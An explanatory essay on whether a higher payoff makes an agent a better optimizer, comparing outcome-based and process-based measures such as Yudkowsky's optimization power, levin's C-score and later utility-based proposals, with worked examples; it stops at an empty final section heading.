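# Is an agent that gets a higher payoff a better optimizer? Judging optimization by results and by decision process

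## The question and the terms it needs

In decision theory and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it is to be an agent with goals), to optimize is to push the world towards outcomes that one prefers. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a company or a chess program. The obvious way to tell which agents optimize better is outcome-based comparison, which ranks them by the results they obtain, whatever produced those results. Process-based comparison ranks agents by how well they choose, given their information and resources. The two methods usually agree, but they can give different rankings when an agent does well through luck or easy circumstances. People who look only at results also disagree about what to measure in them.

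A short exchange from July 2018 concerns that last disagreement. In *A universal score for optimizers*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI alignment research), levin (2018) wanted a number that would give meaning to the claim that the program AlphaZero is better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess. levin proposed the C-score, which is minus the logarithm of the share of available actions that are at least as good as the one taken. In the comments, Alex Mennen objected with an example of two agents, each with three possible utilities (numbers for how good an outcome is to the agent). One can get 0, 0.9 or 1 and takes 0.9, while the other can get 0, 0.1 or 1 and takes 0.1.

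Both agents chose the second best of three options, so both get the same C-score. Mennen thought this undesirable, because intuitively the first agent is the more successful optimizer. levin called the point controversial and reported the opposite intuition, that the first agent earned more but was only "an equally good optimizer". Mennen replied with an argument about how large a mistake each agent must have made. They disagreed about whether the first agent deserves credit for the gap between 0.9 and 0.1, not about the options, the utilities or the choices.

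### Three ways for payoffs to mislead

The question whether a higher payoff makes a better optimizer runs together several situations that need separate treatment.

Two agents can do equally well by rank but unequally by payoff. For example, two job-seekers might each take the second best of their three offers. One gets a job almost as good as their best offer, while the other gets a job hardly better than their worst.

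A weaker agent can get a higher payoff by chance. Suppose rain is more likely than not, and two walkers have the same preferences. One takes an umbrella and the other doesn't. If the day stays dry, the walker without the umbrella gets the higher payoff because he didn't have to carry one.

Equally skilled agents can also get different results because their circumstances differ. If two people who are equally good at finding food look for a taco, one in Berkeley and the other in a desert, only the one in Berkeley will find one. The two places come from a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a forum post that reviews several proposed measures.

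We could settle the walkers' case by repeating the outing until luck averages out, and the taco-seekers' case by swapping their places, which would reverse the result. Neither test can settle Mennen's example. Every action in it has one fixed outcome, so luck can't explain the first agent's 0.9, and repetition would only reproduce the gap. We also can't test how each agent would do with the other's options, because we know only what each chose from its own options, not how it chose. levin's reply in effect treats the pair like the taco-seekers, with both agents choosing equally well but one having better options. Mennen thinks the higher payoff reflects a better choice.

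### What a utility number means

An agent's payoff is the utility that its own utility function assigns to an outcome. How much we can infer from a payoff depends on what that function contains.

The simplest description of what an agent wants is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without measuring how much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two standard conditions on such an ordering. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options, and transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. If an ordering of finitely many options meets both conditions, we can always assign the options numbers that rise with preference, and any other numbers in the same order would do just as well. So if Mennen's agents have only an ordering, then 0,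 0.9, 1 and 0, 0.1, 1 represent the same preferences, and the difference between them doesn't matter. levin replied that utility functions in games without chance are indeed arbitrary as long as they preserve the order, but that this stops being true once randomness is involved.

From here on, "utility function" is meant in the fuller sense, in which the numbers also express how much better one outcome is than another. This extra information usually comes from choices between a sure thing and a lottery, an idea that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens when the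 chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Read in this way, the 0.9 for Mennen's first agent means that it values its choice as much as a 90% chance of its best option and a 10% chance of its worst. The second agent settled for something it values no more highly than a 10% chance of its best option and a 90% chance of its worst.

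The lottery fixes where Bangkok lies between the two ends, but we can choose any numbers for the ends as long as Cardiff's is higher. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. If they are 1 and 5, Bangkok is 4. Both sets of numbers describe the same traveller's preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant changes none of its preferences, so utility has no natural zero or unit.

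| Agent and scale | Worst option | Option taken | Best option | Share of the range reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller in Bangkok, scale from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Same traveller, scale from 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Mennen's first agent | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mennen's second agent | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Same second agent, all utilities times 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |

In the bottom row, the second agent's payoff is 10, far above the first agent's 0.9, although its preferences have not changed. Comparing the raw payoffs is therefore meaningless. The last column gives the distance from the worst option to the one taken, divided by the distance from the worst to the best, and this fraction stays the same under every permitted change of scale. Mennen's comparison makes sense because both of his agents have a worst option worth 0 and a best option worth 1, so 0.9 and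 0.1 are already fractions of the range open to each.

These fractions do not measure which agent is better off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two people can rank the three cities alike and be indifferent at the same odds, even if one would love Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad of the three. The fractions also depend on which options are counted as open. If the second agent had a fourth option worth −9 and ignored it, its 0.1 would lie 91% of the way up its range, just ahead of the first agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a related problem with a measure that counts every utility from the worst outcome. Adding a terrible outcome that is certain not to happen can make the measured optimization arbitrarily small.

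### Realised payoff, expected payoff and luck

Once chance enters, one action can lead to several outcomes, and "the payoff" becomes ambiguous. The realised payoff is the one that the agent actually receives on a given occasion. The expected payoff of a choice is the average of the payoffs it could bring, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, P is probability and U is utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives numbers for the umbrella example. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Going without is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking the umbrella is therefore the better choice, because its expected payoff is 5. But if the day turns out dry, the walker who left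 the umbrella behind gets a realised payoff of 10, while the walker who made the better choice gets only 5.

Luck is the part of that difference between realised and expected payoff that comes from chance. It is 6 for the walker without the umbrella and 0 for the other. Skill is whatever in an agent raises its expected payoff across repetitions of a problem. The taco-seeker in the desert counts as unlucky if we treat the desert as a bad draw from a set of places where he might have started, but not if we treat it as part of his problem.

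The same encyclopedia entry then changes the utilities but keeps their order. Getting wet is now worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and walking dry and unencumbered 8. The expected payoff of taking the umbrella is 4, and that of leaving it is 4.4. So the walker who left it may not have been careless, and someone who knows only how she ranks the three outcomes cannot tell whether she was. The same problem arises when comparing agents. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) describes one agent that reaches the best state half the time and the third best otherwise, and another that reaches the second best state 99% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. If the four states are worth 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the second agent has the higher expected payoff, 0.891 against 0.55. If they are worth 1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, the first agent does, with 0.525 against 0.099.

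An expected payoff also depends on which probabilities go into it. The formula works with the agent's own degrees of belief, the degrees of belief that its evidence warrants, or the objective chances. Suppose the forecast gives rain a 60% chance on good evidence, while the true chance that day is 10%. By the true chance, leaving the umbrella has an expected payoff of 9, so the walker who trusted the forecast and took her umbrella chose the worse act, even though she chose correctly given her evidence. Outcome-based and process-based comparisons can therefore disagree even after payoffs are averaged over the possible weather. Decision theorists also disagree about what the probability of an outcome "given" an act should mean, which matters in problems where somebody has predicted the choice beforehand.

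### Policies and baselines

Many problems take more than one action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it might meet. For chess, levin proposes scoring whole policies, with the probability of winning as the utility. For a puzzle such as Sudoku, where nothing unexpected happens, a list of moves is enough. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on the post, noted that such lists fail when the environment is not deterministic. If a chess player wrote down forty moves in advance, the opponent's replies would soon make most of them useless or illegal.

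To measure how much an agent has achieved, one also needs a baseline distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes, actions or policies that one assumes in the absence of optimization. This baseline is central to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the starting point for levin's post. Yudkowsky defines optimization power as minus the base-two logarithm of the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the agent did, so a result that was very unlikely without an optimizer gets a high figure.

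Writers use different baselines. levin compares the agent with a bot that picks actions at random. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses one's beliefs about what would happen if one did nothing or took some default action. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* suggests a reference agent, possibly one that does nothing. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses an initial distribution over states of the world, which an agent with no optimizing power leaves unchanged.

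The choice of baseline affects how much of an achievement a result is. Getting a taco is a considerable achievement if the baseline is drawn from life in the desert, but not if it is drawn from life in Berkeley. The commenter who brought up the taco example thought that finding the right default distribution was more or less the whole problem, because doing so requires already knowing what makes some tasks harder than others.

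### Four positions

There are four main answers to the question of which agent optimizes better. Yudkowsky and levin judge an agent by the rank of its outcome, so an agent scores higher when a smaller share of the alternatives would have been at least as good. Mennen also counts the size of the payoff, so a second-best outcome earns more credit if it is close to the best than if it is close to the worst. A third approach is to judge an agent by its expected payoff over many problems, as in the formal measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Hibbard (2008) discusses and adapts. The fourth answer is that the quality of the decision process should settle the matter. The taco commenter leans towards this view, calling Yudkowsky's measure "behaviorist" because it depends on the state an agent reaches and not on how the agent got there.

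## Judging by how the outcome ranks against chance

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power takes three inputs: an ordering of the possible outcomes, a baseline distribution over them, and the outcome that occurred. It doesn't depend on how the agent reached that outcome or how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another.

There is a good case for leaving so much out, because the probability of getting a result by chance can be compared across agents, while raw payoffs cannot. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* draws a parallel with Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which turned a vague idea of information into a quantity that engineers can measure in bits in any setting. levin's claim about AlphaZero and Deep Blue needs a common scale of this kind, because the two programs played different games.

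The measure also covers things that have no beliefs or utilities. Alex Altair, who has tried to build a general theory of optimization on Yudkowsky's idea, includes evolution and even objects that roll to the bottom of a crater. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), he argues that utilities are for choosing between gambles, and that an ordering of states is enough to tell whether a system's state has improved.

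We often know more about where a system will end up than about how it works. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, it is useful to describe something as an optimizer when we can't foresee its steps in detail but can foresee a narrow range of final results.

### From an ordering to a number of bits

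Suppose a puzzle can end in eight equally likely states, which we rank from worst to best, and a solver reaches the second best. We first count the states that are at least as good as the one reached, including that state itself. There are two, which is a quarter of the total. We then take the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal, and log₂ 4 is 2, so the solver gets 2 bits. If the states are not equally likely, we add up their baseline probabilities instead of counting them. The general formula for an outcome x is:

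OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the baseline probability. Each extra bit halves the probability of doing as well by chance. The best of the eight states scores 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9.

Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because the probabilities involved are usually very small. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. On this scale, levin points out, moving from the top 10% of results to the top 1% counts as much as moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Each step adds about 3.3 bits.

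Altair gives an example with ties. Three coin flips have eight equally likely results, but someone who cares only about the number of heads sorts them into four groups.

| Heads in three flips | Probability of exactly this many | Probability of at least this many | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |

No state scores below 0, so a state picked at random scores above 0 on average, about 0.8 bits in this case. Altair is uneasy about this because he feels an average state should score 0 and the worst state should score below 0. He expects to rely more on the difference between the scores of an earlier and a later state, which is 0 if nothing changes and negative if the later state is worse.

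### Surprise when there is no optimizer

We can also read the number of bits as a measure of how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were at work. Yudkowsky connects this with Bayesian updating, the rule for revising beliefs given new evidence. On his account, a highly optimized result is strong evidence that some optimizer produced it.

A commenter replied that this repeats a familiar mistake in statistics. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we see a result of only 10 bits. A random outcome would be that good only once in 1,024 tries, yet the result is evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done far better. Bayesian updating compares the probability of the actual outcome with an optimizer to its probability without one. Optimization power leaves out the first probability and replaces the second with the probability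 of doing at least as well without an optimizer. The commenter is right that a high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer, but this doesn't matter much when we already know that two agents are optimizing and want to compare them.

A comparison must get the agents' preferences from something other than the result. If someone flips a coin 30 times, we could always claim that a mind wanted the sequence that came up, and credit it with 30 bits of optimization. To prevent this, Yudkowsky says that describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should make our whole description of events shorter. It doesn't in the coin example, because specifying the sequence the mind supposedly wanted takes about 30 bits. He also sees no point in attributing a wish to a coin that always lands heads, since "it always lands heads" is a simpler description.

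### The C-score and the two agents

levin's C-score applies the same calculation to actions. If an agent with utility function u takes action a, then:

C(u, a) = −log₂ (number of actions at least as good as a ÷ number of available actions)

The fraction in the brackets is the chance that levin's random bot does at least as well as the agent.

Mennen's two agents, with payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1, each took the second best of three options. Two of the three options were at least as good as the one taken, so both agents score log₂ (3/2), or 0.585 bits. This is below the bot's average of 0.72 bits, since the bot would get 0, 0.585 or 1.585 bits with equal probability.

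levin's reason for ignoring the gap between 0.9 and 0.1 is that neither game involves chance, so only the order of the utilities matters. We could rewrite the second agent's 0.1 as 0.9, and it would still make the same choice from every set of certain outcomes. Nobody who watched it play such games could tell the difference, so it would be odd if its quality as an optimizer depended on which number we wrote down.

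This argument works for an agent that never faces a gamble. If the agent faces gambles elsewhere, its choices among them will show whether its middle option is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. The difference between 0.9 and 0.1 is then a fact about the agent, even if the game we score it in involves no chance. The dispute between levin and Mennen is therefore about whether we may use information from outside the game.

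In principle, we can estimate a C-score by trying actions at random and counting how often they do as well as the agent's. If none of 1,000 random actions does, we can be fairly confident that the agent scores more than 8 bits. In chess, though, a random policy is so unlikely to match a good player that we would never sample one that does. levin suggests sampling mainly from good policies and correcting for the bias afterwards, but this requires a better player than the one we want to measure.

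### What a lucky guess is worth

When we apply the measure to a single outcome, luck counts as much as skill. Suppose two people try to open a safe that has 1,000 possible combinations. One knows the combination, the other guesses, and both open it on the first try. Each scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, against a baseline of random guessing.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also scores actions, by taking the probability-weighted average of the optimization power of their possible outcomes. A wrong combination leaves the safe shut, which is the worst outcome and scores 0. A guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the safe, so guessing scores an average of 0.01 bits, while using the known combination still scores 10. This distinguishes guessing from knowing only if the probabilities reflect what the guesser knew. Someone who had inspected the lock would have been certain that the number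 he dialled would open it, and using that person's probabilities would give his guess the full 10 bits again.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed a similar fix, calling the score on one occasion "optimization pressure exerted" and the average score expected over many occasions "optimization power". A few trials can give a poor estimate of that average. For example, a machine might leave an eight-state puzzle in the second-best state twice and in the best state once, for an average of 2.33 bits. If it nearly always reaches the best state in the long run, its true average is close to 3 bits.

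Averaging deals with luck, but it again requires us to say how much better one outcome is than another. In the umbrella example, the chance of rain is 0.6, and the walker most prefers staying dry without an umbrella, then carrying one, then getting wet. To turn her ranking into bits, we need a baseline walker, who might toss a coin or might take an umbrella only one day in ten.

| How often the baseline walker takes an umbrella | Bits for dry without it | Bits for carrying it | Average bits for leaving it | Average bits for taking it |
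|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 2.32 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| One day in ten | 1.47 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 1.12 |

Getting wet scores 0 in both rows. Leaving the umbrella looks like the better choice when measured against the coin-tosser, but taking it looks better when measured against the walker who seldom takes one, even though the weather and our walker's preferences are the same in both rows. With the original utilities of 0, 5 and 10, taking the umbrella had the higher expected payoff, 5 compared with 4.

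The reversal happens because the average treats bits as utilities, although they depend on how rare an outcome is, not on how much the walker wants it. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* points out that if we use a reference distribution to convert ranks into bits, we are back to maximizing a value. The post concludes that this casts doubt on whether a purely rank-based notion of optimization is useful, since most interesting environments are uncertain in practice.

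Altair answers this in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* by separating optimization from agency. In Altair's view, optimization is movement up an ordering, while weighing uncertain prospects is something agents do, and they need utilities to do it. The measure then still describes what happened to a system. But this also means that ranks alone can't tell us which of two agents optimizes better when their results depend on chance.

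Yudkowsky had already suggested another way to score decisions, which requires knowing the agent's utility function and the probable consequences of its plans. We rank the plans by expected utility and calculate how likely a plan chosen at random is to be at least as good as the agent's. With the original utilities, taking the umbrella is the better of two plans and scores 1 bit, while leaving it scores 0 even if the day stays dry. This method removes luck and ranks the plans in the same order as expected payoff, but only because the ranking now depends on utilities.

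### Merging and splitting options

Mennen also objected that the C-score depends on how we list the actions. Merging several similar actions with the same utility into one changes the score. His first agent has options worth 0, 0.9 and 1, and takes the one worth 0.9. If we list ten slightly different ways of carrying out the worst option, there are twelve actions, two of which are at least as good as the one taken, so the score rises from 0.585 to 2.585 bits. If we instead split only the best option into two, the score falls to 0.415 bits. The agent is no better or worse in either case. levin agreed but had no firm solution.

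If we use probabilities, the score doesn't depend on how finely we divide the options. Suppose the baseline gives the worst option a probability of 1/3 and we split that option into ten versions with a probability of 1/30 each. The total is still 1/3, so the score is still 0.585. Altair notes that the same holds for a continuous range of states. Stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change the probability of doing at least as well, as long as the states stay in the same order.

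A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described an extreme case with one outcome in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a vast number in which they break in different ways. If we rank the first outcome highest and count every outcome equally, anything looks like a superb optimizer, because the laws of physics do continue to hold. A sensible baseline gives that outcome nearly all the probability, so achieving it scores almost nothing. Using probabilities therefore answers Mennen's complaint, provided we can justify the probabilities we choose.

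### The repeated number game

levin found a further difficulty. An agent picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and receives that number as its utility. If it picks 8, it scores 1.7 bits, because 8, 9 and 10 are at least as good. Now let it play several rounds, pick 8 each time, and care about the total. We compare its total with every possible sequence of picks. In two rounds, for example, 15 of the 100 possible pairs add up to at least 16.

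| Rounds | Share of sequences at least as good | Bits for the total | Bits if we score each round and add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/10 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 15/100 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 84/1,000 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 495/10,000 | 4.3 | 6.9 |

The agent found a fairly good answer once and then repeated it, but its score keeps rising. levin suspected that this was an artefact of the definition, not a sign of a better optimizer.

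One defense of the rise is that it follows from additivity, a useful property of Yudkowsky's measure. When two problems are independent, the probabilities of doing well on each multiply, so the bits add. A machine scores 3 bits for solving the eight-state puzzle once and 6 for solving it twice. The total is a reasonable measure of how much the machine has achieved. To measure how good it is, we can divide by the number of puzzles, which gives 3 bits however many it solves.

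Dividing the bits by the number of rounds doesn't give a constant figure for Levin's game. The result falls from 1.7 bits per round after one round to 1.1 after four, because an agent that cares only about the total values a 6 and a 10 as much as two 8s, and these mixed sequences make its total easier to match by chance. To get a constant figure, we have to score each round separately, as in the last column, and then divide.

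The Bayesian reading also explains why the total rises for an agent that always picks 8. Random picks average 5.5, and the longer the agent keeps beating that average, the harder it is to attribute its total to chance. We become more confident that its picks aren't random, although it has become no more skilful. An agent that always picks 5 falls below the average, so its score shrinks towards 0 as the game goes on, from 0.74 bits in one round to 0.64 in two.

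In reply, Vanessa Kosoy proposed using random programs as the baseline instead of random actions. The programs run on a machine that can execute any program, and shorter ones are more likely to be chosen. A program that always picks 9 is short, so it has some fixed probability, and it beats the agent however many rounds they play. If that probability were one in a million, the agent could never score more than about 19.9 bits. The limit makes sense because repeating one number takes no more thought in the thousandth round than in the second. But the limit depends on the programming language, which determines how short the program is.

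Yudkowsky remarked that Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, but the program has to find good moves in every game. A thousand wins therefore count as one achievement if we are judging the programmers and as a thousand if we are judging the program.

### Choosing the baseline

The replies about merged actions and repeated games both rely on a suitable baseline. An example from the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows how the baseline affects the score. Someone builds a robot to tidy a room and believes that without it the room would have only a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits. The score would have been higher if the builder had thought that chance was even lower.

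Other commenters found it strange that a fact about the robot should depend on someone's beliefs. One worried that an observer who understood the robot perfectly wouldn't be surprised by a tidy room, so the robot would no longer count as an optimizer. But the baseline describes the room without the robot, so learning how the robot works doesn't change it. The commenter who gave the example added that we could replace the imagined alternatives with an experiment, in which we set up two identical messy rooms, put the robot in only one, and compare what happens.

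In other cases it is harder to decide what "without the optimizer" means. Altair imagines space probes that land on a cloudy planet and roll to the bottom of craters. This is surprising if we know only that the planet is roughly spherical, but not if we know about the craters. He then imagines a rocket that carries samples back to Earth. We could compare its arrival with a random position in the space between the planets, or with a random outcome that uses the same amount of fuel. The more we build into the baseline, the less the rocket seems to have achieved, and Altair doesn't think there is always an objective way to choose the baseline.

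Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) proposes measuring a system against its own default behaviour. We average how far the system moves up the ordering from many starting points, and credit a particular run only with what it achieves beyond that average. A probe that would reach the bottom of the crater from almost anywhere gets little credit for doing so. This method still requires someone to choose the starting points.

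People also use baselines without noticing. Yudkowsky suggests that we tend to measure solutions against what a person would find obvious, so we give a machine no credit for doing something that humans do easily, no matter how unlikely a random process would be to do it. He thinks this is partly why people say there has been no progress in AI.

Abram Demski doubts that we could write down a general procedure for constructing the baseline for measuring optimization without first having a way to pick out agents. He takes up an example in which a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he expects to arrive whichever way the friend goes. To measure how well the friend is optimizing, we might use a baseline in which the driver turns at random at every junction. That baseline doesn't match Yudkowsky's real beliefs, so to construct it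 he has to forget that the friend is trying to get to the airport while remembering the roads, the car and everything else. Demski concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define agents by their optimization power, but it is less serious when we already know who the agents are. If we know the friend is an agent, we can remove him from the story. We still have to say what replaces him, because a car without a driver stays where it is, while a driver who turns at random will occasionally reach the airport.

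How much that choice matters depends on what we are comparing. If two drivers set out on the same trip and we rank the results in the same way, the driver who gets the better result can't score lower under any shared baseline. A different baseline can widen or close the gap between them, but it can't reverse their order. The baseline can affect who comes out ahead if we average over uncertain outcomes, as with the umbrella, or if we compare agents that face different problems, as levin wanted to do with Go and chess.

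## Whether the size of the payoff should count

A score based on rank is the same for all second-best results, including the 0.9 and 0.1 that Mennen's two agents got when each could have had 1. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also expresses Mennen's intuition that a result close to the best should count for more than one far below it.

Alex Altair had made a more general version of this point in 2012, in *mathematical measures of optimization power*, when he still hoped to measure optimization with utilities. Suppose two optimizers reach equally good outcomes, and a tenth of the alternatives would have been better in each case. The first optimizer's better alternatives are only slightly better, while some of the second's are enormously better. Both have the same optimization power on Yudkowsky's measure, which ignores the size of these differences, but Altair thought the first was more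 impressive. Similarly, an optimizer that avoided disasters seems to deserve more credit than one that avoided slight disappointments.

### What a mistake reveals about the agent

Mennen argued for his intuition in the comments under levin's post. If an agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, it is hard to explain why it would take anything but the best one. An agent that takes the second best has presumably misjudged its options. A small misjudgement is enough to make a payoff of 0.9 look better than 1, but only a large one could make 0.1 look better.

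Mennen gave no numbers, so suppose each agent estimates the value of every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose also that the errors in these estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two errors is then also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141. The first agent prefers 0.9 to 1 if that difference is more than 0.1 in the wrong direction, which happens about 24% of the time. The second agent prefers 0.1 to 1 only if the difference is more than 0.9 in the wrong direction, which is 6.4 standard deviations and happens about once in ten billion times.

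If we see an agent make the second mistake, we should therefore conclude that its errors are usually much larger than 0.1. Suppose we initially think an agent is equally likely to be careful, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, or careless, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Mistake | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Chance that the agent is careful, given the mistake |
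|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring 0.9 to 1 | 24% | 47% | 34% |
| Preferring 0.1 to 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 26% | Less than 1 in a billion |

On this argument, a high payoff is evidence that an agent estimates well, not part of what makes it a good optimizer. If we could inspect the estimates themselves, we would no longer need that evidence. Mennen gives a process-based reason for a conclusion that looks outcome-based.

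The argument also assumes that the errors are equally large in both problems. If the second agent's options are nine times as hard to judge, so that its errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, it prefers 0.1 to 1 exactly as often as the first agent prefers 0.9 to 1. In that case levin could say that the two agents are equally good and the second has a harder problem.

The normal distribution also makes large errors extremely rare, but not all large mistakes are that rare. Suppose that one time in twenty, an agent doesn't notice its best option and takes the second best. The first agent then goes wrong about 28% of the time and the second about 5%. The worse mistake is still the rarer one, but by a factor of less than six, compared with more than two billion before. We also assumed that the errors are independent. If an agent overestimates all its options by the same amount, the errors cancel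 out and it makes neither mistake.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops a measure that also treats a mistake as less likely the more utility it loses. The measure is how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single decision, the model agent chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(β·u(a)), where u is utility and β is competence. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more reliably. We use the β that best predicts the real agent's choices. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the result, because halving β then gives the same predictions.

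Their example is a mouse that can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 in units of the natural logarithm, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

A β of about 2.2 best predicts the choice of Mennen's first agent. With that β, the model assigns the agent's choice a probability of 42%, compared with 33% for random choice, a gain of 0.33 bits. The second agent also scores 0.33 bits, but with a β of about −2.2, as if it were trying to avoid utility. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure scores minimizing a utility function as highly as maximizing it, and that one could add a minus sign whenever a policy does worse than random. With that change, Mennen's agents score +0.33 and −0.33.

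### Early attempts to include utilities

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to build payoffs into Yudkowsky's formula. It sets the worst outcome's utility to zero, then finds the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. The score is minus the logarithm of that share. This measure is sensitive to terrible outcomes that never happen, and it also fails to capture the intuition behind it. In Mennen's example, the worst option contributes nothing to the baseline's expected utility, so all of it comes from the other two options. For both agents, those two are exactly the options at least as good as the one taken, so the share is 1 and both agents score 0 bits.

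Altair's proposal from 2012 concerns change over time. He wanted a score that is positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also thought that a constant level of optimization should make expected utility grow exponentially, because it is natural for optimizers to improve themselves and get better and better returns. This led him to:

OP = EU′ ÷ |EU|

Here EU is expected utility and EU′ is the rate at which it changes. If expected utility is 10 and rises by 1 a day, the score is 0.1. Adding 90 to all the utilities changes none of the agent's preferences, but it lowers the score to 0.01.

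Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero after all, since an optimizer with no resources can't do anything. A commenter replied that Altair was confusing the utility of the present world with the resources for improving it later. The commenter would have been content with EU′ alone, which needs no zero but still depends on the unit of utility.

Mennen also took part in this discussion, six years before his exchange with levin. He suggested dividing by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the agent's options. The score is then the expected utility of the chosen action minus the average over all available actions, divided by that standard deviation. It doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of the utility scale. In his later example, the first agent's options average 0.63 and the second's average 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.45 in both cases, so the first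 agent scores +0.59 and the second −0.59. The second agent's score is negative because its choice, though its second-best option, was worse than choosing at random would have been on average.

### Six requirements and what they leave open

In 2023, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had worked on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, approached the problem from the other end. They wrote down what a good measure should satisfy and asked which measures do. The score depends on the baseline distribution p, the distribution q that the agent's action brings about, and the agent's utility function u. They had six formal requirements:

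- Small changes in p, q or u change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding a constant to all the utilities leaves the score unchanged.
- The score is 0 if q has the same expected payoff as p.
- A higher expected payoff gives a higher score.
- If the agent randomizes between two distributions, its score is the weighted average of their scores.

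They called the last one convex-linearity. A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that are hard to get directly from utility functions, and it shouldn't collapse when someone adds an impossible outcome to the list.

They proved that a measure meets the six formal requirements exactly when it has this form:

Score = k × (expected payoff under q − expected payoff under p)

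The factor k is positive and can depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on what the agent achieves, so the measure is just expected payoff with a different zero point and unit.

The proof starts from convex-linearity, which makes the score of a distribution the average of the scores of its outcomes. If we write v(x) for the score of outcome x, then v is a utility function, and the fifth requirement makes it rank all lotteries the same way as u. The proof then uses the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. As *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states it, two utility functions represent the same preferences over lotteries only if we can turn one into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

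The traveller who chose between cities illustrates why. Any function that ranks lotteries as she does must give Bangkok a value three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, so only the zero point and the unit are left to choose. The fourth requirement fixes the zero point by making the baseline score 0, which leaves only the unit, k.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took this as moderately strong evidence that no measure can satisfy all seven requirements, but left open the possibility that a well-chosen k would be interesting. The result is disappointing for someone who hoped for a theory of optimization as fruitful as Shannon's theory of information, but it matters less for comparing agents. If two agents share a utility function and a baseline, they also share k, and every measure of this form ranks them by expected payoff.

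If two agents have different utility functions, the scaling factor k can affect their ranking, and the six requirements don't determine k. We could, for example, divide by the standard deviation or by the distance between the best and worst outcomes. In Mennen's example, the ranking is the same whatever positive k we use for each agent, because the first agent does better than the random baseline and gets a positive score, while the second does worse and gets a negative one.

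A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that any choice of k could be fair in general. Suppose we build two identical agents and give one an easy goal and the other an almost impossible one. We could say they are equally good, since they differ only in their goals, or that the first is better because it reaches its goal. The commenter concluded that we can use utilities to compare agents only if they have the same utility function.

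### A gamble that scores well and pays badly

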